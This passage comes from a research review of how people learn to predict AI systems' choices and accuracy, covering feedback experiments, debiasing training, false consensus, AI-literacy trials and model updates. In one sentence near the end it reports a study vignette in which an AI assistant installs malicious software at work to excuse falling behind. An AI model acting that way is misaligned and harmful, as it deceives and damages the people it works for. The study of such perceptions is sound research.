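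Participants counted on success more often after a record of mostly successes than after its mirror image of mostly failures. The difference was 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the human and 30 for the dice. A direct comparison showed no significant difference between the AI and the human, while a regression showed a slightly stronger reaction to the human. Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", but the clearest result is that participants reacted much more strongly to both forecasters' records than to the dice's.

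Arguably, people should have done the opposite. The threshold for the dice stayed the same within a record, so six successes out of eight were good evidence that success was likely. Predicting whether a stock will rise or fall the next day is close to guessing, so the same record is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. People who assume that an AI's results reflect skill may learn too much from a lucky run.

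Participants did not give extra weight to recent successes by the AI or the human. When the successes came late in a record instead of early, participants' expectations barely changed for the AI or the human but were about 14 points lower for the dice, as if they thought a failure was due.

Finally, the researchers told participants how many of their 24 decisions had been correct and let them choose between an AI and a human forecaster for one more round. They had selected the outcomes so that some participants did well and others badly. Among those who had started with the AI, 65% chose it again after mostly good results and 47% after mostly bad ones. Among those who had started with the human, 25% and 12% chose the human again. The effect of bad results did not differ significantly between the two groups, so there was no sign that they put people off the AI more than the human. However,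 the feedback was about participants' own decisions on the forecasts, so bad results were weaker evidence against the AI than seeing it fail would have been.

### Predicting an AI's choice, seeing it and predicting again

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether people can learn what an AI chooses. Its three experiments, with 975 people in total, used a trust game in which a player with 10 points could invest them in one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received 30 points and decided how many to return. Before investing, the player could ask both candidates a question. After investing, the player predicted how much each would return, then saw both decisions. Each round brought a new pair of candidates, so players had to learn about types of candidate instead of individuals.

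When all the candidates were human, players learned well. At first they expected candidates to keep their promises, but they came to expect less. Over the whole game they predicted an average return of 12.8 points, close to the actual 12.3.

In other groups, half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4. The bots' returns also varied less and matched their promises more closely. But players who didn't know which candidates were bots chose bots in 41% of rounds and humans in 45%. They attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' selfishness to bots.

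Players could have identified the bots by the length of their messages, which were about two and a half times as long as the other candidates'. Always choosing the candidate with the longer reply would have selected a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one. The feedback was accurate and complete, but players did not connect it to message length, which would have helped them predict the next choice.

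When the researchers labeled the bots, players avoided them at first, but over repeated rounds they learned what bots and humans each tended to return and came to prefer the bots. The label made early decisions worse, but it let players learn about bots and humans separately. In the spaceship experiment by Kandul and colleagues, labeling the AI pilot did not help people predict its landings, but those participants got no feedback.

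This is good evidence that people can learn an AI's typical choice when they know which choices are the AI's. But the task favored learning because players saw the same kind of decision each round, the bots did not adapt to them, and each round also showed what the rejected candidate would have done. The experiment tested whether players learned how generous the bots were in this game, and a player who had learned this would still have to guess how GPT-4o would divide money in a different one.

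A 2019 experiment gave a more pessimistic result. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a bot or a person. Half were misinformed about which. People who believed they were playing with a bot cooperated less throughout the game, although the bots were better than humans at keeping cooperation going. A note telling another 190 people that treating the bot like a human would bring better results made no difference.

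Several differences could explain why these players did not change their behavior. Each faced a single partner, so they could not compare bots with humans. They also made no predictions. Someone may correctly expect a bot to cooperate and still defect because they don't mind taking points from a machine.

The bot also learned from its partner. Its initial target was the payoff from mutual cooperation, but it lowered that target when people defected, which made it less likely to seek cooperation. The target fell further when people knew that it was a bot. Users who expect an adaptive system to be uncooperative can therefore help make it uncooperative, and the feedback they get will then support their expectation.

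### Delayed, missing and selective feedback

In ordinary use, people rarely get such quick and complete feedback. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan, and the model that recommended the loan may no longer be in use by then. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Faster learning is an advantage only if the feedback is representative, and users often don't notice errors. If an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right and the user notices 8 of the 20 mistakes, the AI will appear to be right 92% of the time. A user who started with an accurate belief of 80% would become overconfident, and would do so faster by updating at the full Bayesian rate than at half that rate.

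Spitzer and Holstein asked 240 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or to delegate the judgment to an AI. Participants first rated their own and the AI's general ability, then how suited each was to 12 particular cases. They received no feedback on whether a decision was correct.

General beliefs about the AI continued to influence judgments of particular cases. Relative to those general beliefs, people's judgments of the AI varied less from case to case than their judgments of themselves. They also rated the AI about 10 points higher for particular cases than in general. Showing participants how accurate the AI was for different kinds of people reduced this gap to 3 points, which was no longer significant. But the gap was 8.5 points among participants who also saw how income varied between groups, so more information did not reliably help.

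The gap between participants' general ratings and their case ratings, which Spitzer and Holstein call "AI optimism", doesn't show that participants overestimated the AI. Participants gave general ratings by agreeing or disagreeing with statements and case ratings on a slider from 0% to 100%, so some of the gap may come from the difference in scales. The average case ratings in the four groups ranged from 75% to 80%, close to the 77% of cases the AI got right in testing.

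People's choices also affect which feedback they get. In the experiment with 60 mathematics problems, participants saw only the result of the person or AI they had chosen. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that never using an AI can be a stable outcome, however good the AI is, because someone who doesn't use it sees no results that could change their mind.

When people see an AI's results only by using it, pessimism is harder to correct than optimism. Suppose 1,000 people try an AI that is right 80% of the time, and anyone who sees two wrong answers at the start quits. About 40 people will quit (0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000) and may go on believing that the AI is useless. About 640 will see two correct answers at the start and may expect too much, but they will keep using the AI and can discover its mistakes.

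Everyday use may also give people no feedback on the kind of choice they later have to predict. This may have been true of the frequent AI users in the experiment by He and colleagues.

Biswas and colleagues suggest that AI products could show users a running record, such as how many factual answers they have verified in a session and how many were correct. Their experiment did not test this. A record could help people who update too slowly or forget past results, but errors that users don't notice would still bias it. It should also list each kind of task separately, because a single total could encourage users to apply their expectations from tasks the AI does well to tasks it does badly.

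## Training studies from research on correcting human judgment

Psychologists have long studied slow learning and projection. Debiasing researchers have spent decades testing whether warnings, feedback, practice or changed procedures can correct such errors. Some checked months later whether the correction had lasted, which few studies of AI users have done.

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, describe three approaches to reducing bias: paying people to be accurate, changing the task, and training the person. Suppose a user wrongly expects a travel agent AI to share their preference for cheap flights. The developer could change the task by having the AI show its choice before it books. A trainer could instead teach the user to notice when they are projecting their own preferences onto the AI. Training could help with any AI, whereas the task change works only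 in products that include it, but training helps only if the user remembers it at the right moment.

Paying people for accuracy may do little by itself if they don't know what they are doing wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which people could consult an AI that was usually wrong. Payment raised their share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, but people without the AI got 27% right.

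### Training people to judge their own confidence

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tried to teach people to match their confidence to their accuracy. In the first experiment, participants answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions, stated how likely each answer was to be right, and got detailed feedback after each session. They improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

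Such a fast improvement suggests that participants mostly learned to adjust the numbers they reported, for example by saying 75% instead of 90%. This adjustment helps only on tasks where the original error is similar. If a user learns to take 15 points off their confidence in a chatbot's legal answers, but their confidence in its arithmetic was already accurate, doing the same for arithmetic would make their expectations worse.

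The kind of feedback also matters. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal compared several kinds of feedback given to people who made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Calibration feedback, which shows people how often they were right at each level of confidence, made them better calibrated. An AI product could give similar feedback by telling a user, "You were 90% sure of 40 answers, and 28 were right." Like an overall accuracy figure, this would not show the user which answers to doubt.

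Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. Without feedback, people should expect to be well calibrated only if they view the events as independent. Suppose a user thinks a new model is equally likely to get 90% or 50% of tax questions right, and so gives each answer a 70% chance of being right. This estimate is sensible but will turn out to be about 20 points too low or too high. Poor calibration can therefore reflect uncertainty about the system instead of a bias. The objection is weaker when the user gets feedback after every answer, because they can soon tell which kind of model they have.

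### Games, videos and follow-up tests

Morewedge and colleagues compared two kinds of training in two experiments. Some participants watched a 30-minute video that explained three biases and how to avoid them. Others spent about an hour playing a detective game in which they made judgments that revealed the same biases. After each level, the game showed players how biased they had been and gave them advice and practice. Everyone took a test before the training, immediately afterwards, and again online 8 or 12 weeks later.

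The first experiment covered biases such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Overall bias fell by 46% immediately after the game and was still 35% lower after eight weeks, compared with 19% and 20% for the video. The second experiment included social projection, the assumption that other people share one's own feelings and values. The table shows how much each bias fell in that experiment, in standard deviations.

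| Bias | Game, immediately | Game, after 12 weeks | Video, immediately | Video, after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (giving too much weight to the first information considered) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Representativeness (judging probability by resemblance to a typical case) | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Social projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

After 12 weeks, the video worked about as well as the game for anchoring and representativeness, but its effect on projection had almost disappeared. Projection may be harder to correct without practice and personal feedback, although the game also took twice as long.

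People who watched the video scored higher on recognizing the biases immediately afterwards than people who played the game (74 out of 100 compared with 63), but the game reduced bias more. A quiz on what projection is would therefore be a poor way to check whether AI users have stopped projecting.

The training also helped with problems it had not covered. The first game taught three forms of confirmation bias, but the tests included six. Eight weeks later, players did about as well on the untaught forms as on the taught ones.

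The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no untrained group. The researchers rotated three versions of each test, but participants may still have improved because they had taken a similar test before. About a fifth of the participants dropped out before the follow-up. The evidence that the game worked better than the video is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of either effect.

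Longer training may have longer-lasting effects. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, report that a college course reduced some biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations and that the effects lasted at least 16 months.

### A decision without reminders

Daniel Kahneman, among others, doubted that such training would help outside the laboratory, where nothing reminds people to watch for bias. *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested this with 290 business students in Paris. The students played the first detective game in sessions spread over 20 days. They also solved a business case that nobody linked to the game, in one of their regular classes, some before playing and others after.

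In the case, the head of a racing team had to decide whether to race despite a risk of engine failure. The researchers adapted the case from one modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The story and the payoffs favored racing, but students who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail at that day's low temperature.

Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained ones. The published version, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, describes this as a 19% reduction. Most trained students still made the wrong choice, but the result is good evidence that training can work even when people don't know they are being tested for bias.

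The students picked their own training sessions, so those who trained early may already have been better decision makers. They did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the training may have caused this. Sellier and colleagues reply that the effect remained when they controlled for those scores and for grades. It also remained among the 50 students who trained within a day before or after the case, who were probably more alike. In that group, 50% of those who had already trained chose to race, compared with 86% of those who had not yet trained. However, the true difference could be from 6 to 54 percentage points, and neither check fully replaces random assignment.

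Another objection is that the training may have only made students more cautious, since withdrawing was the safe choice. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but the researchers found that confidence did not explain the effect. Trained students also wrote fewer arguments for racing. Because caution was right in this case, a second case in which withdrawing was the mistake would be needed to show whether the students had learned to weigh evidence or only to be cautious. The researchers acknowledge in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* that the finding comes from a single field experiment and needs replication.

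### The false consensus effect

The closest human parallel to self projection is the false consensus effect, which Ross, Greene and House documented in four studies in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). In a well-known example, they asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board with a slogan such as "Eat at Joe's". Students who agreed gave higher estimates of how many of their peers would agree than students who refused did.

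Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tested whether education and feedback could remove the bias. In their study, 122 students said whether they agreed with 40 statements, such as "I like poetry", and later estimated the percentage of adults who would agree with each. One group first read that people who agree with a statement usually overestimate how many others agree, and that people who disagree usually underestimate that number. Another group saw the true percentage after each estimate. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

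| Group | Average estimate by those who agreed | Average estimate by those who disagreed | Gap in points | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 57.7% | 45.0% | 12.7 | 22.4 |
| Education | 55.0% | 43.0% | 12.0 | 22.5 |
| Feedback | 54.8% | 43.9% | 10.9 | 18.3 |
| Both | 54.8% | 45.7% | 9.1 | 19.3 |

Education did not make the estimates more accurate. Feedback reduced the average error by 3 to 4 points, because students learned to make less extreme estimates. Neither significantly reduced the gap between the estimates of people who agreed and people who disagreed. The gap was smallest in the group that got both, but that group had the highest average on another measure of bias, which was calculated separately for each student.

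Krueger and Clement call the false consensus effect "ineradicable" in their subtitle, but a one-hour session with a one-paragraph warning is too little evidence for that. Their feedback gave students the right answer but left them to work out why they had been wrong. Morewedge and colleagues reduced social projection with a longer game that showed players how much they were projecting. Large rewards for accuracy do not seem to eliminate the false consensus effect, according to SPSP, a professional society for social psychologists.

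The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected that some projection is rational, because one's own answer is evidence about other people's. If *k* of the *n* people someone knows about agree with a statement, and every level of agreement seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the share who agree is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

A person who knows only their own answer should therefore estimate 67% if they agree and 33% if they disagree. By this standard, a gap of 13 points is modest. Projection even helped the students' accuracy in the experiment. When Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, the slight correlation between the students' estimates and the true percentages disappeared.

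Krueger and Clement reply that people should give their own answer less weight as they learn about others. They asked 222 students to imagine the sandwich-board study and to suppose that 20 randomly chosen students had all agreed to wear the sign. By Dawes's formula, a student's own answer should then change the estimate by only about 4 points (22/23 compared with 21/23). But students who would have worn the sign gave estimates about 15 points higher than those who would have refused.

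Dawes's defense does not apply well to self projection onto an AI, because it depends on people belonging to the population whose views they are estimating, and a user's generosity is not a sample of GPT-4o's. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people projected onto the AI almost as much as onto other people. Krueger and Zeiger's earlier results had given some reason to expect less projection onto a machine, since they found that people projected excessively onto their own gender but not onto the other.

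Feedback might improve users' predictions of an AI more than it improved the estimates of Krueger and Clement's students. Learning how many adults like poetry does little to help someone estimate how many are afraid of spiders, but seeing an AI split money evenly in one game is useful evidence about what it will do in a similar game. Users could then predict the AI well without losing the tendency to project, and might project again when they face an unfamiliar kind of decision.

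### Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's

Developers can also ask users to answer a question themselves before they see the AI's answer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists this and delaying the AI's advice among the strategies researchers have studied to reduce overreliance. Earlier research cited in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance.

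Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's gives users information they might otherwise miss. Suppose a user gets 60% of yes/no questions right, an AI gets 80% right, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 56% of questions (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and the AI will be right on 86% of those (0.48/0.56). When they disagree, the AI will be right 73% of the time (0.32/0.44), so the user knows to check those answers more carefully. But the AI is still the better choice when they disagree, so a user who can't check and defends their first answer out of pride will do worse than one who always accepts the AI's.

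Committing to a guess before seeing an AI's may make people more reluctant to switch. In the lie-detection experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, all participants guessed first, and they seldom switched even to the most accurate AI's guess. But no group saw the AI's guess first, so the experiment can't show whether guessing first contributed.

Asking users to answer first also makes reliance easier to measure. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes experiments that count only cases where a user's first answer differs from the AI's, since accepting advice one already agrees with is weak evidence of reliance. In one condition, users also had to wait 15 seconds after seeing the advice, to encourage them to read an explanation.

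Research on false consensus suggests that committing to a choice before predicting does not increase self projection, though in theory it could by making people more aware of their own choice. Krueger and Clement cite earlier work in which the bias was relatively small when people gave their own answer before estimating other people's, and the order made no difference in their sandwich-board experiment. These results ease the concern that He and colleagues inflated self projection by having participants choose before they predicted.

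### AI-literacy training

AI-literacy training teaches people how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them. In an encouraging early result, Chiang and Yin found that a short text about a model's weaker performance on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) cites their work as evidence that literacy makes people more discerning rather than just more trusting.

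Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, got a less favorable result. They randomly assigned Estonian high school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The 36 students in the final sample then solved eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

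| | Brief introduction | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct recommendations ignored | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Mistaken decisions out of eight | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The reduction in overreliance was not significant, but students ignored correct advice significantly more often. The text seems to have made them warier without helping them tell good advice from bad. Students who took longer to decide were less likely to accept wrong recommendations but more likely to ignore correct ones. This was only a correlation, but prompts that slow people down could have the same drawback.

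The sample was very small. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had skimmed the AI-literacy text, which may have made the groups less comparable. Students who declined a recommendation could not choose ChatGPT's answer afterwards, so a student who wanted to solve the puzzle alone counted as ignoring correct advice, even if they would have reached the same answer.

Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that got worse during the experiment. Urging people to distrust the AI did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*. However, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* found that reminders to verify an AI's answers reduced both overreliance and underreliance, according to Puppart and Aru's summary. These reminders may have worked better because they gave people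 something to do besides being suspicious.

In other trials, people rated their own trust, confidence or knowledge. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about risk reduced people's trust in language models for health information by 0.45 standard deviations. Only participants who already knew more about AI became more confident about when to rely on it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played a language model going through training, and 133 did a control activity. The first group rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, but trust fell by about the same amount in both groups.

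People's ratings of their own knowledge can be a poor guide to how well they use AI. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people with higher AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. This correlation does not show that training makes people overconfident.

Training can make people more selective about when to use AI. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see an animation, a set of images or neither. On a five-point scale, people's intention to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions was 3.1 in the control group, 2.7 after the images and 2.4 after the animation. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change. This selectivity is more useful than a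 general loss of trust. However, the trial measured only intentions, and people can learn which questions are risky without learning how ChatGPT will answer them.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, came closer to training people to predict AI behavior. In a two-hour workshop, French students aged 13 to 15 predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer from a language model, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, the students solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half of them left out important information.

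The 76 students who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% among 40 students who had not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other students. Their judgments of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt, as they should. They did not accept significantly fewer of the good prompts, so the workshop seems to have avoided the problem that Puppart and Aru found.

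The benefit was still modest. Students who had attended the workshop scored 11.4 out of 20 on the problems, compared with 10.3 for the others, and they were not significantly better at telling good prompts from incomplete ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop may have taught students to act on their doubts more than to notice when something was wrong. They assigned whole classes to the two groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability. They also didn't ask students to predict the chatbot's answers in the final session, so the study doesn't show whether practice made those predictions more accurate.

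*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes that AI-literacy programs include reports on how a model can be expected to behave, to correct how users generalize from one task to another. This would combine training with disclosure. A trial could have users predict a model's choices before and after reading the report, and compare their predictions with those of a group given only general lessons about AI.

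## Evidence on transfer across decision domains and models

The debiasing game by Morewedge and colleagues also reduced forms of bias that it did not cover. AI users would benefit from similar transfer because they keep finding new tasks for AI systems and developers keep replacing those systems.

### Three kinds of transfer

Suppose a user learns that a model splits £10 evenly with a stranger. If this helps them predict how the model would split £50, the lesson has transferred to a new case of the same type. If it helps them predict how much the model would bet on a gamble, the lesson has transferred to another decision domain. If it helps them predict how the next version or a competitor's model would split the £10, the lesson has transferred to another model.

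People can also overgeneralize from what they learn about a model. If the next version keeps all the money, a user who still expects an even split would have made a better prediction without the lesson. Researchers therefore need to check whether predictions in the new setting became more accurate, not only whether they changed.

Most experiments that teach people about an AI then test them only on new cases of the same type. Popowski and colleagues tested people on new posts ranked by the same algorithm, and Mozannar and colleagues tested them on new photos with the same AI. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) used a question-answering game to study how people learn what errors a translation system makes. Fluent and intermediate speakers improved consistently with practice, while those with only basic language skills struggled to adapt.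 Speech transcripts helped, but highlighting likely errors encouraged overreliance.

Cabrera and colleagues tested behavior descriptions on hotel reviews, satellite images and birds, but each participant did only one task, with descriptions written for it, so the study did not test transfer between domains. A test of transfer would give people descriptions in the bird task and then measure whether they did better on the satellite images without descriptions.

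### Generalizing from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people infer about an AI from a single answer. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

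For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. To find more informative pairs, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. The judgments therefore overrepresent cases where people generalize, and don't show how often people do so in everyday use.

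People's reactions were fairly predictable. In a final test on 492 pairs of questions, the researchers gave BERT both questions and told it whether the model had answered the first correctly. BERT then predicted whether most people would change their estimate for the other question. The score was the probability that BERT would rank a pair where most people changed their estimate above one where most did not, so guessing would score 0.50.

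| Basis for the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Whether the first answer was correct | 0.60 |
| The same, plus whether both questions came from one task | 0.69 |
| BERT, trained on earlier judgments | 0.81 |
| GPT-4, given ten examples | 0.64 |

BERT would probably have scored lower on ordinary pairs. Two-thirds of the test pairs came from the 1% that had earlier been predicted most likely to change people's minds, and the rest came from the 1% predicted least likely to. These extremes should be easier to tell apart than typical pairs.

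BERT predicts that, for random pairs, people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a correct one. People also seem to have a rough theory of which abilities go together. Dreyfuss and Raux note that participants generalized from mathematics to physics but not to literature, as they might when judging a person.

A smaller experiment used chemistry questions and logic puzzles to compare generalizations about AI with generalizations about people. Participants knew that some answers came from humans and some from AI systems, but not which. The more confident they were that the next answer would be right, the more often it was right if it came from a human, but this relationship was less clear for AI. Because participants didn't know the source of each answer, prejudice against AI can't explain the difference. However, only 15 people supplied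 the human answers.

### Why a more capable model can do worse

These generalizations can make a better model less useful. In an example adapted from Vafa and colleagues, model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people find easier. A user has 100 questions of each type. After trying model A, they give it only the arithmetic questions and get 100 correct answers. After seeing model B solve the hardest problems, they give it all 300 questions and get 200 right and 100 wrong.

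Model B can answer every question that model A can, but it correctly answers only 67% of the questions it receives, compared with 100% for model A. If a wrong answer harms the user more than a correct one helps, the user would have been better off with model A.

The researchers looked for this problem in eight real models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. They compared each model's answers with the beliefs that people would have about them, and scored each question as

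*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the believed chance that it is right, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. They then divided the average score by the highest possible one. When *α* is 1, the score represents a user who needs to be 50% sure before relying on the model. When *α* is 99, it represents one who needs to be 99% sure.

GPT-4 had the highest score for the less cautious user (0.569) and Alpaca the lowest (0.466). For the very cautious user, Alpaca scored higher (0.392) than GPT-4 (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so these models do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

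The evidence for this is thin, because the difference of 0.013 comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. When *α* is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers. The scores imply that people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about a 61% chance on the questions Alpaca got wrong.

The score also doesn't account for how many mistakes a model makes. Suppose a weak model gets 600 of 1,000 questions wrong and a strong one gets 200 wrong. If users accept 61% of the weak model's wrong answers and 62% of the strong model's, they accept 366 wrong answers from the weak model and 124 from the strong one.

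The beliefs in this comparison came from BERT, and nobody chose which questions to give to a model. So the study shows how a more capable model could do worse when people choose what to ask it, but not that this happens often. The models also date from around 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about the ones people use now.

### Newer evidence on generalization

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

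The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, as happened with simple problems in Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment. But participants bid an average of 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones. The difference was not significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with abilities unlike a human's if its pattern of errors is clear, much as they accept a calculator.

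Participants also seem to have reacted too little to the number of errors. Someone who expected the observed success rate to continue, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. The actual gap was 6 cents rather than 20. But participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so some may have doubted their own skill more than the tool's.

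People may also expect an AI's ability to be more uniform than it is. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer sets of 12 questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Without feedback, they expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points and the other person to beat them by 0.8. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less between types of question than a person's.

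Feedback changed participants' estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even at the end, they rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 points above a human with similar scores. Someone who thinks an AI is about equally good at everything will apply what they learn about it on one topic to all the others, whether or not it fits. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that beliefs about the AI's accuracy carried over from one task to others, although its accuracy differed greatly between tasks.

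### Transfer between kinds of preference

No published trial appears to have corrected people's predictions of an AI's choices in one preference domain, such as risk, and then tested their predictions in another, such as generosity. He and colleagues asked the same people about both domains but did not correct any predictions. A trial could show half the participants GPT-4o's average wagers, then ask everyone to predict its gifts.

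A lesson about an AI's behavior in one domain can transfer to another only if its choices in the two domains are related. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested for such a relationship by fitting a statistical model to language models' responses in two domains and using it to predict their responses in a third. For less capable language models, these predictions were significantly less accurate than in an easier test. More capable models may therefore be consistent enough for some lessons to transfer, but a person who has seen a few choices has far less data than the statistical model was fitted to.

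### When distrust spreads to other systems

People who hear bad news about one AI readily apply it to others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies of this with 3,724 people. In one, participants read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care fell from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate benefits in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

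The researchers argue that people see algorithms as much more alike than humans are. In another study, they told some participants that states used different contractors, so their algorithms had very little in common.

| Expected likelihood of errors (1 to 7) | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| No note about differences | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Note saying that the systems or people differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |

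With the note, the difference between the algorithm and the person was no longer significant. Such a note would probably not have removed a general dislike of algorithms. In a separate study, participants who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge generalized as much as the others, so a specific statement about how systems differ may help more than general AI education.

Everyone in these studies read about a failure, so the ratings don't show how much reading about it changed people's expectations. The right amount of spillover also depends on how the systems are related. If two states buy their software from unrelated companies, an error in one state's software is weak evidence of errors in the other's. But two chatbots with different names may run on the same model, and users should then expect them to share many faults. A note stressing their differences would make those users' expectations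 less accurate.

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) found a similar effect for moral behavior. Participants read about an assistant that installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. They thought worse of AIs in general when the researchers gave the assistant a name and called it an AI, but did not think worse of humans in general when the researchers called it a human.

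In an earlier experiment with narrower groups, the effect spread from one human assistant to others about as much as from one chatbot to others. So people also generalize within a group of similar humans, but they seem to treat "AI" as one such group. Some questions resembled predictions, such as how likely AIs were to do something illegal against orders, but these had no correct answers, so the experiments can't show whether participants' expectations became less accurate.

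The effects of poor performance can carry over in the same way. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) found that people who had seen one algorithm do badly were less willing to use unrelated ones, according to a summary by Biswas and colleagues.

### Updates that break what users have learned

An update to an AI system can make a user's accurate expectations wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to the hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions with the more accurate version if she still trusts it on those patients.

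In one experiment, online workers played a game in which they sorted objects with an AI's help. The AI was right 80% of the time and failed on a recognizable type of object, such as blue squares. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for working out the answer themselves. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers were given an updated AI that was right 85% of the time.

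Workers did better after an AI update if it only removed errors, for example if the AI now failed only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. If the update introduced new errors, they did worse than workers who had kept the old, less accurate AI, because they had to learn again when to trust the updated one.

Under these payoffs, an outdated rule can be costly. A worker who knew exactly when the old AI failed would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object (80% of 4 cents). Suppose the new AI fails on a completely different 15% of objects. A worker who kept the old rule would accept correct recommendations on 65% of objects and wrong ones on 15%, earning only 0.2 cents per object (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). A worker who had learned nothing and accepted every recommendation would earn more, at 1 cent per object.

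To measure this kind of disruption, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

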